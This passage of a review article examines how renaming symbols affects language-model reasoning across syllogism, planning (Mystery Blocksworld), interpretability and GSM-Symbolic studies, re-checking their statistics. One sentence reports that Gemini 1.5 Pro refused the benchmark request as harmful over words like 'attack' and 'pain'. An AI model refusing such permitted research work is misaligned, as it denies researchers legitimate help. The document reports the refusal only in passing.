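| Valid, unbelievable | 96.0% | 53.9% |
| Invalid, believable | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 91.9% | 97.2% |

The majority vote was right 96% and 90% of the time in the two conflict groups, where going by belief alone would score zero. The models must therefore have followed the logic in most cases. They were 1.7 points less accurate on invalid arguments with believable conclusions than on those with unbelievable ones, but with about 240 arguments per group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

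The logic solver had a content effect of 26.3, but most of this came from a tendency to answer "invalid". Faulty translation of awkward sentences caused this tendency. For example, a double negative such as "There are no humans that are not made of glass" could be translated as its opposite. Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid.

### Thirty problems with new symbols

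The renaming pilot in *INDUCTION* started from meaningless symbols, unlike the syllogisms, whose original words had meanings that could mislead. In this benchmark, a model sees several small collections of objects, some of them marked, and must write one logical formula that picks out the marked objects. Since the old symbols, such as P, and the new ones, such as Foo, are both neutral labels, the pilot could reveal a dependence on the letters common in logic textbooks, but not on the meanings of words.

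After the renaming, Gemini 3 solved 10 of the 30 problems instead of 12, and GPT-5.2 solved 22 instead of 20. The pilot doesn't report which problems changed, but a net change of two is weak evidence of an effect for either model. The evidence would be strongest if only two results had flipped, both in the same direction. Even then, McNemar's test gives p = 0.50, because two coin tosses match half the time. Any additional flips would have to cancel out, which would weaken the evidence further.

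At least six problems would have had to flip, all in the same direction, to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That is a change of 20 points, so the pilot could easily have missed a smaller but important change. The results are also compatible with a lot of hidden instability. Gemini 3's flip rate could have been anywhere from 7%, if only two results changed, to 73%, if it never solved both versions of a problem. *INDUCTION* concludes only that performance does not collapse, which is about as much as 30 problems can support.

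### Rewriting is not renaming

A researcher can also do the reverse of renaming, keeping the names and changing the sentence's form. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "If it rains, the ground gets wet" to "The ground does not stay dry whenever it rains". The two sentences are logically equivalent, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations. This kind of change tests whether a model can work out a sentence's meaning from an unusual form.

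Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions. These are the results for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, without worked examples:

| Task | Questions | Change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 272 | Double negatives and similar rewrites | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | 300 | "Brother" becomes a chain of relatives | 52% | 46% (short chain), 45% (long chain) |
| Number series | 284 | Numbers become planet names or codes | 77% | 60% |
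| Directions | 252 | Added detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

Borah and colleagues conclude that models parse questions "without deep understanding". But most of the changes also add auxiliary demands. A longer route has more turns to track, and a chain of relatives has more links to follow. The number series come closest to renaming, but numbers are not interchangeable labels. The pattern in 2, 4, 6, 8 is arithmetic, so a solver given "Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn" must turn the names back into numbers to find it.

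Some of the published examples aren't strictly equivalent either. One replaces "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", but a sister-in-law can be a wife's sister, whose husband is not one's brother. Another turns "Humans are mammals" into a denial that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new version also requires that there be something that is not an animal.

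Flawed questions probably don't explain the whole drop, because two people who took the test averaged up to 99% on both the original and the changed questions. The drop on the logic questions is the most striking, although it depends partly on the prompt. With worked examples, GPT-5's score fell from 87% to 59%. Those questions kept familiar words such as "human" and "mammal", so the difficulty came from the form of the sentences, which a renaming test doesn't change.

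## Planning problems with renamed actions

Planning problems are easier to rename fairly than ordinary sentences, because a formal language can state all of their rules. In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top of it.

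Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, supplied 600 small Blocksworld problems for testing language models. They added versions that keep every rule but replace the names with misleading words or random strings. The version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld. Here is the rule for picking up a block from the table, followed by a typical goal:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
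|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block C | Attack object c |
| Must be true before | C is clear, C is on the table, the hand is empty | Province c, planet c, harmony |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding C | Pain c |
| Becomes false | C is clear, C is on the table, the hand is empty | Province c, planet c, harmony |
| Typical goal | C is on B | Object c craves object b |

Suppose block B starts on top of block C. To get C onto B, a solver unstacks B from C, puts B down, picks up C and stacks it on B. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. The prompt gives the rules for all four actions, so a solver can find the plan without knowing that the objects are blocks. Many other vocabularies would work too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, an analysis of the inner workings of the model QwQ-32B, lists twenty, including one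 whose actions are "prosecute", "acquit", "testify" and "appeal".

Consistent renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for plans. The planner checks which actions the current facts allow, works out what each would change, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. It uses names only to check whether two are the same. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this property in 1998, when he put disguised problems into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular puzzles.

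### From near zero to partial success

Early language models did depend on the names. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems but only one with misleading words and none with random strings. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, extended the comparison to newer models, including an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are the results without a worked example:

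| | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Worked examples helped GPT-4 only a little. It scored 4% on Mystery Blocksworld with one example, and 9% when the example also described the situation before and after every action. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused the request as harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

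The ordinary and Mystery prompts differed in more than the names they used. The ordinary prompt explained the rules in everyday prose, while the Mystery prompt listed the facts that each action required and changed. But when both versions used the same formal notation, GPT-4 still solved 106 problems with the ordinary names and only 3 with the Mystery names, so the names did affect its performance.

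Neither a key to the renamed words nor feedback on errors closed the gap between ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a full key, explaining for example that "object a craves object b" means that block A is on top of block B. Its score rose only to 10%, compared with 35% on the ordinary problems. In the 2023 study, a program checked GPT-4's failed plans and pointed out the errors, for up to 15 rounds. With this feedback, GPT-4 repaired 41 of 50 failed plans in ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld.

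Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since real reasoning "should be robust to name change". The results support this conclusion well for GPT-4, which could solve almost nothing without the familiar words. But robustness to renaming is too strict as a general standard for reasoning. Of 50 people who each attempted one ordinary problem, 39 found a valid plan. People would probably do worse on the Mystery version, which would tell them to "feast" one object from another, but the researchers did not test them on it.

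o1-preview broke the pattern. It solved more than half of the Mystery problems, so it could work from the stated rules at least some of the time, but it still lost 45 percentage points. It also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems with random strings impossible, which it never did with ordinary names. Names were not its only difficulty, however. On 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%.

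### Eight kinds of problem under random names

PlanBench's problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, 360 in all, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The domains include rearranging up to 477 blocks (Blocksworld), running an elevator (Miconic), pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack).

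Every model got one attempt at each task and could not use tools such as a code interpreter. The prompt contained the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist for writing a valid plan. A validation program checked every step of each answer. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, predicate and object with a random string.

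| | Standard names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner, which had 30 minutes per task, when the tasks used standard names. When random strings replaced those names, it solved three fewer tasks than the planner. A model that needed familiar words to plan could not have solved that many renamed tasks, so the 2023 conclusion about GPT-4 does not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

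The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks is less certain. The domain totals show that at least 22 of its results changed, with 18 tasks lost and 4 gained. If only those 22 changed, the loss would be statistically reliable. But gains and losses within a domain cancel out in the totals, so more results may have changed. If more than about 45 of the 360 did, the net loss could be due to chance. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many changed.

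### Did Gemini recognise the puzzles?

In its written working on the obfuscated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure alone. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the grid and the way objects moved when pushed. It consistently identified four domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner).

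If its success with random strings depended on recognition, its score should have collapsed in the domains it did not recognise. It lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks there. In the recognised domains, it lost 3, 7 and 1 and gained 4 in Transport. The net loss was seven tasks in each group:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains that Gemini recognised | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
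| Domains that Gemini never recognised | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

This rules out recall of familiar puzzles as the main explanation for Gemini's score. Corrêa and colleagues conclude the same but accept that recognition may have helped in the four domains where it occurred.

Results from the other two models are some evidence that it did help. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the rest, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Losing the names therefore seems to lower performance most in those four domains, perhaps because models have learned standard strategies for them. Gemini may have avoided a similar loss by recognising the puzzles. But the domains also differ in other ways. Childsnack and Spanner, which Gemini did not recognise, need plans that repeat the same few actions, and such plans may be easier to write whatever the actions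 are called.

Gemini may also have recognised more than its working showed. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, point out that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's working. The summary could omit a brief recognition, so "never" may be too strong.

### The same answer for more work

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more working on the obfuscated tasks. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may have failed some tasks that it could have solved with a higher limit. o1-preview also took longer on the renamed versions of the 600 small problems, averaging 40 seconds with ordinary names, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second in all three cases.

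Accuracy alone therefore understates how much a model benefits from names. A model that needs twice as much working to find the same plan after renaming is invariant by the usual definition, even though the original names reduced the working it needed. Names also affect accuracy whenever the working is limited. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a robot-planning system on four versions of Blocksworld. Misleading words made the model Qwen3-32B write longer working, and the system needed a higher limit for each call to the model before it could beat an earlier system's 70% on that version.

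### Hard problems and hard names

A planning problem can be difficult because it needs many steps or because its description is hard to follow. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separates these causes by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the action and predicate names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless strings. Renaming does not change the length of the shortest plan, which the paper uses as its measure of structural difficulty.

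| Names replaced | Problems solved by Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, but the overall fall is probably real. The net loss of 11 problems between the first and last rows is statistically reliable if no more than 25 of the 40 results changed, but Debnath and colleagues do not report how many changed.

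The paper attributes the whole fall to the loss of meaning, but its account of the errors suggests another possible cause. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A malformed action can be a copying mistake, and meaningless strings are harder to copy than words. Copying is an auxiliary demand, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the loss of meaning.

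The study also compared ways of predicting how many steps a problem needs. The best was a long-established estimate that assumes actions never make any fact false. Its correlation with the true number of steps was 0.89 in ordinary Blocksworld and 0.92 in a disguised version. Because this estimate ignores names, it would rate all five versions of a problem as equally difficult, but the language model solved far fewer problems once most of the names were gone. Anyone deciding whether to trust a language model with a planning problem therefore needs to consider the names it uses as well as the number of steps it needs.

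Bohnet and colleagues changed the description more deeply by turning Blocksworld into a puzzle about a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. The table became the root of the graph, each tower became a chain of points leading away from it, and lifting a block became detaching the last point in a chain. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large problems in this form, but it began to fail occasionally when the goal had around 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. In ordinary Blocksworld, it still produced the shortest possible plans with more than 100 blocks.

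Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about structure and does not just recall how to stack blocks. The result supports this, because advice such as "clear the tower first" appears nowhere in the graph puzzle. But "root", "leaf" and "detach" are standard graph terms that accurately describe the operations. Because the experiment replaces one informative vocabulary with another, it is weaker evidence than a test with random strings about how the model performs without informative names.

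### Are real words worse than random strings?

In the game-playing study by Świechowski and colleagues, all four models did worse with everyday nouns than with random strings. On the 600 PlanBench problems, o1-preview did the opposite:

| | Test | Real words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Blocksworld | 53% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Games | 52% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Games | 31% | 41% |
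| GPT-OSS 120B | Games | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Games | 0.1% | 6% |

Several differences between the studies could explain this. The strings in the games had five to eight characters, while those given to o1-preview had 16, as in "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", and were probably harder to keep apart. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format when they introduced the strings. The Mystery words had been public since 2022, so o1 may have been trained on them. The researchers made the random version partly to check for this, and the lower score on that version is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In *EvoPlan*, as in the games, Qwen3-32B did worst with misleading words.

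The "everyday" nouns in the games were also odd. Published examples include "openvessel" for a cell of the board and "calmcompass" for the opponent. "Openvessel" does not obviously conflict with any rule of a game. The lower scores may therefore come partly from the awkwardness of the names, as well as from their meanings, which is the explanation Świechowski and colleagues propose.

The same study has a clearer example of outside knowledge causing errors. In a game called *farmers*, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows a new kind of goods loses the old kind, but the written rules leave this out. The two Gemini models applied the missing rule anyway and predicted the wrong state. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes, but it did not follow the rules as written when it simulated the game.

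The drop in accuracy from renaming also grew with the number of moves. With placeholders such as term1 and term2, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 9 points lower than with the original names after one move and 18 points lower after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that without meaningful names, models are worse at keeping track over long sequences. A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model got 99% of single moves right with the original names and 97% with new ones, and one mistake spoiled the final state, its accuracy after ten moves would be 90% and 74%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 16 even though later moves were no harder than the first.

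## What changes inside a model as it works with new names

Reasoning models such as o1-preview solved many renamed planning problems, but fewer than with the ordinary names. Researchers can't determine from accuracy alone how the models handled the new names. A model might learn from the rules that "attack" means picking up a block and use the word that way, or the usual meaning of "attack" might keep interfering. With openly available models, researchers can investigate this directly by recording and altering the numbers inside the network.

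In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025. They gave it 300 four-block puzzles in ordinary words and with 15 sets of false names. QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but 35% with the first set of false names, which came from Mystery Blocksworld. Its reasoning grew from an average of about 3,600 tokens to 16,200.

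### Which names hurt most

The researchers later added five more sets of names. These are some of the results from their comparison of all 20, in which the Mystery names scored 33%:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
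| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names hurt performance most when they form a coherent but wrong story, such as gardening or opening and closing, because the model then has more trouble setting aside their usual meanings. They added the extra sets to test this idea, with mixed results. Opening and closing fits it well, but cooking is just as coherent and scored 27%, slightly above the 25% average for the 14 sets of real words in the main experiment. The nonsense words form no story, yet they scored only 29%.

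Direct contradiction may also matter. In one of the worst sets, "release" means picking up a block and "grasp" means putting it down. The gardening set similarly uses "plant" for picking up and "harvest" for putting down. A model that reverts to the usual meanings would choose the opposite of the action it needs. But contradiction can't explain the result for "open" and "close". Each set also renamed the facts about the blocks, so the action names may not be the whole cause.

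QwQ scored highest, 65%, with random strings. It recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings into the familiar actions, using about 2,000 reasoning tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers left this set of names out of their internal analysis because the model skipped the gradual adaptation they wanted to study. They did not see this recognition with the other sets.

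Translating names back can help other models too. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), asking the models to translate a renamed Blocksworld into ordinary terms raised o4-mini's success rate from 40% to 64% and DeepSeek-R1's from 33% to 55%.

### Following an action through the working

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. The vector for "attack" starts out the same wherever the word appears, and each layer adds information from the preceding text. Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked how these vectors changed:

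1. They chose a point in the working, such as 4,000 tokens in, and found every mention of "attack" in the 100 tokens before it.
2. They averaged the vectors for those mentions over a batch of workings.
3. They did the same for the other three actions and subtracted the average of all four from each.
4. They repeated this for the other sets of names and averaged the vectors for each action across the sets.
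5. They measured how closely the vectors matched at different points in the working.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows why the subtraction matters:

| Action | First set of names | Second set of names | Either set, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | (6, 3) | (1, 9) | (0, 1) |
| Put down | (6, 1) | (1, 7) | (0, −1) |
| Stack | (8, 2) | (3, 8) | (2, 0) |
| Unstack | (4, 2) | (−1, 8) | (−2, 0) |

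The average is (6, 2) in the first set and (1, 8) in the second. Subtracting each set's average from its vectors removes what all the words in that set have in common and leaves what distinguishes one action from another. The researchers compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two "pick up" vectors have a similarity of 0.54 before the subtraction and 1 after.

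In QwQ, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike as the model reasoned. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. In the deeper layers, the vectors clustered by action, regardless of name. The vectors from ordinary Blocksworld also moved toward this shared pattern, so the model adapts its vectors for familiar words to the puzzle too.

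Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that the vectors for different actions grew less alike, and they concluded that the model actively separates the actions. But the subtraction itself causes part of this drop in similarity. It makes the four vectors in each set add up to zero, so when matching actions become more alike, different actions must become less alike on average.

### Could the change be a by-product?

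The method builds on an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The input didn't include the grid itself, but the model's vectors gradually took on the grid's layout, and the model learned to predict valid next steps.

Words with related meanings kept more of their old structure. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled circle, the usual order remained the strongest pattern in the vectors and the new order was weaker, though the model still learned to predict the new neighbours. A similar effect could explain why a coherent set of names, such as the gardening terms, is hard to reinterpret.

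Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler account of the grid result. To predict a valid step after "apple", the model only has to recall which words followed "apple" earlier. The parts of the network that support this recall mix each word's vector with the previous word's, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. When Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, the grid appeared, so it could be a by-product of the recall. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, concluded that both mechanisms contribute. When they added a vector for one layout while the model was following another, the model's predictions shifted toward the added layout, but scrambled vectors had almost no effect.

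The same doubt applies to QwQ. Its reasoning mentions "attack" where it would otherwise mention picking up a block, so the similar surrounding text could make the vectors alike even if the model didn't use the similarity. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether accuracy changes.

### Changing the vectors

In the first test, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from about 7,000 tokens into successful workings and injected them early in the working on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention of an action or fact, they blended two parts of the model's own vector with one part of the later one. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over 14 sets of names:

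| Layer | Later vectors from the same set | Later vectors averaged across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

The averaged vectors did slightly better at every layer, as expected if the useful information does not depend on the names. The largest gain, 1.8 points, is about 25 extra puzzles out of 1,400. Three of the eight gains are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but none would be after a standard correction for making eight comparisons. Accuracy rose by as much as 11 points on a single set of names, but that was the best result of four layers and may be partly luck.

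Two controls help interpret these gains. Random vectors lowered accuracy slightly at layer 20 but raised it in the earliest layers, perhaps because they blurred the misleading meanings of the words. The second control shuffled the vectors, so that "pick up" might receive the vector for "stack". Shuffled vectors lowered accuracy in the middle layers, up to about layer 20, but from layer 30 onward they helped about as much as the correct ones. The gains from layer 30 onward are therefore poor evidence that the model used the meaning of each action. The gain at layer 20 is better evidence, though the shuffled control covered fewer sets of names.

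In the second test, the researchers completely replaced the vector at each mention of an action or fact between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. The new vector was based on the average across all the sets, which removed most of what was specific to a word like "attack". QwQ did better with these vectors than with shuffled ones, so the averaged vectors carried usable information about the actions. But it also stayed reasonably accurate when a single vector stood for every action, so it could get much of what it needed from elsewhere in the text.

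In a third test, subtracting the adapted vectors over the same stretch lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. All three tests suggest that the adaptation helps the model solve puzzles. But the measured effects are a few points at most, while QwQ scored 61 points lower with the Mystery names, so much of its behaviour under new names remains unexplained.

### Adaptation without success

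Kharlapenko and colleagues also fed QwQ's written reasoning to its base model, the version from before reasoning training. The base model's vectors converged similarly, though slightly more slowly, even though it could not solve any Mystery puzzles by itself. The base model therefore already had the ability to adapt, and reasoning training seems to have taught QwQ to write out reasoning long enough for the adaptation to happen.

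A DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size showed the same convergence but solved only 8% of the puzzles under the Mystery names, so convergence is not a sign that a model can solve them.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reported a similar gap in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They showed four open models a walk over a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. The models' vectors reflected the grid, but the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

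In simpler tasks, models can use representations that don't depend on names. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-70B correctly completed 95% of patterns such as A-B-A, made from randomly chosen tokens. By swapping vectors between prompts, the researchers found that early layers convert each token into its role in the pattern, middle layers predict the next role, and late layers look up the token that fills it.

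Training can also encourage such methods. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on equations whose letters stood for different things in every sequence, so the networks could not learn a fixed meaning for each letter and had to work it out from the equations. For example, if dc = c, then d leaves other elements unchanged, so dp = p. The networks scored 97% or more on problems they could solve by copying an earlier equation, spotting an element like d or ruling out answers, but about 60% on problems that required combining several equations.

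### A network that cannot tell the names apart

The symbol-invariant transformer, which Işık and Li built in 2026, doesn't have to learn to ignore names. It makes one copy of the problem for each interchangeable symbol. For the formula "a or (b and not c)", the copies are:

| Copy for | What the network processes |
|---|---|
| a | THIS or (OTHER and not OTHER) |
| b | OTHER or (THIS and not OTHER) |
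| c | OTHER or (OTHER and not THIS) |

The network processes every copy with the same weights, the numbers it learns in training. The copies share information through an average, which does not depend on their order. At each symbol's position, the network uses the vector from that symbol's copy, which keeps the symbols distinct. The score for putting "a" in the answer also comes from the copy for a. If p, q and r replace a, b and c, only the labels of the three copies change, so the answer must be the same apart from the renaming.

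This proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so it would hold even for an untrained network that gave meaningless answers. When the task was to find true or false values that make a formula true, the network was right 98% of the time after training on 800,000 examples and 70% after training on 80,000, but its invariance score was 100% in both cases. Changing how the network's two halves communicate cut its accuracy on a harder test from 95% to 29%, although the same proof still applies. An ordinary network trained on randomly renamed formulas reached an invariance score of 93% with five symbols, but its invariance was not guaranteed.

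GPT-5.2, by contrast, solved 99.7% of the formulas, but its invariance score with five symbols was only 1%, meaning 120 renamings of one formula produced about 119 different answers on average. Işık and Li switched off its reasoning for the invariance test, so the two figures come from different settings. Many formulas also have several correct answers, so a model can change its answer after a renaming and still be right. For example, "a or b" is true if either symbol is true.

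## School and olympiad problems with new names, numbers and spellings

Once an exam question and its answer are on the web, a model may have trained on both, so its score on that question may reflect memory as well as skill. Researchers can write new questions, but then they have to show that these are as hard as the old ones. Changing the names, numbers or spellings in an old question takes less work and allows a direct comparison between the two versions. A model that has memorized the old version should do worse on the new one.

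Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a public 2021 collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One question, fifty versions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these questions into templates. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. As a template, it could read:

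*A call from a [place] costs $[a] a minute for the first [n] minutes and $[b] a minute after that. How much does a call of [m] minutes cost?*

The answer is a × n + b × (m − n), which is $31 for the original numbers. The template also needs conditions, such as m being larger than n. A program then fills the gaps at random. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all, and made three kinds of change:

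- **New names:** people, foods, places and currencies change, but the answer stays the same. This is a renaming test.
- **New numbers:** the method stays the same, but the answer changes.
- **An irrelevant clause:** Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

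When only the names changed, average scores stayed close to the originals. New numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them most. These are the results for four models, including a version with two extra conditions that do matter, such as a discount on large bills:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 questions | 95% | 96% | 87% | 85% |
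| New names and numbers | 95% | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Two extra relevant conditions | 88% | 94% | 42% | 38% |
| One irrelevant clause | 63% | 77% | 22% | 18% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They also noted that Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 points, although every set required the same reasoning.

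That 12-point spread is no larger than chance would produce. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma's was 3, and 50 scores with that deviation typically span 13 or 14 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a question should get it right whatever the names, so there should be no spread. This invariance requirement is a reasonable ideal for names, but the sets also had new numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder.

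### Testing the drop again

The 5,000 new questions provide less evidence than 5,000 independent questions would. If a model can't solve the phone question, it will probably fail most of the 50 versions for the same reason. The original set contains each question only once, so luck on a few questions can change a model's score on it by several points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 open models and allowed for both problems with a mixed-effects model. This is a statistical method that gives every question its own level of difficulty and then estimates how much harder the new versions are on top of that:

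log-odds of a right answer = level for this question + effect of being a new version.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The researchers tested how much the estimate depends on the choice of questions by refitting the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 questions drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. If nearly all the estimates have the same sign, the effect is unlikely to come from a few unusual questions.

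The estimated effect on the base version of Gemma 2 9B would lower a 50% chance of a right answer to about 30%. The model's overall score fell less, from 69% to 61%, because it got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models, and all 8 did worse on the new versions. After a correction for testing 20 models, only the result for Microsoft's small model phi-2 remained significant. Długosz and colleagues call the original conclusion premature, but their results don't rule out a drop. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. Also, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because every model answered the same questions. If the original versions happened to be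 easier, all the models would score lower on the new ones.

The original versions were probably easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions contain larger numbers. When they took number size into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation because models calculate well with numbers of this size. In their own check, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its written calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a solution takes four calculations, this 0.6-point difference would lower the score by about 2 points.

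The clearest case is phi-2, which fell from 60% to 40% with the original prompt. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, it scored 63% on the original questions and 67% on the new ones. It could still work out which calculations the new questions required, but had trouble doing them. The original conclusion, that models rely on learned patterns, better fits the base version of Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral 7B. The researchers found no better explanation for these models' drops, though the drops also stopped being significant under four other prompt formats.

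The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results, from 50% to 26% for the base version of Gemma 7B. In the rerun, this version scored 48% on both the old and the new questions. In the original results, the chat version of Gemma 7B also scored 26% on the new questions, although it had scored only 33% on the old ones. The original results probably contain a copying error.

### Irrelevant or just unclear?

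The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, and the rerun by Długosz and colleagues did not cover them. These clauses add information that the solver has to assess, so they test something other than renaming. A reader may also assume that a detail in a school problem is there for a reason. In another example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, someone buys bread and muffins, and the question asks how much more the bread cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a solver could reasonably think the question is about the items that remain.

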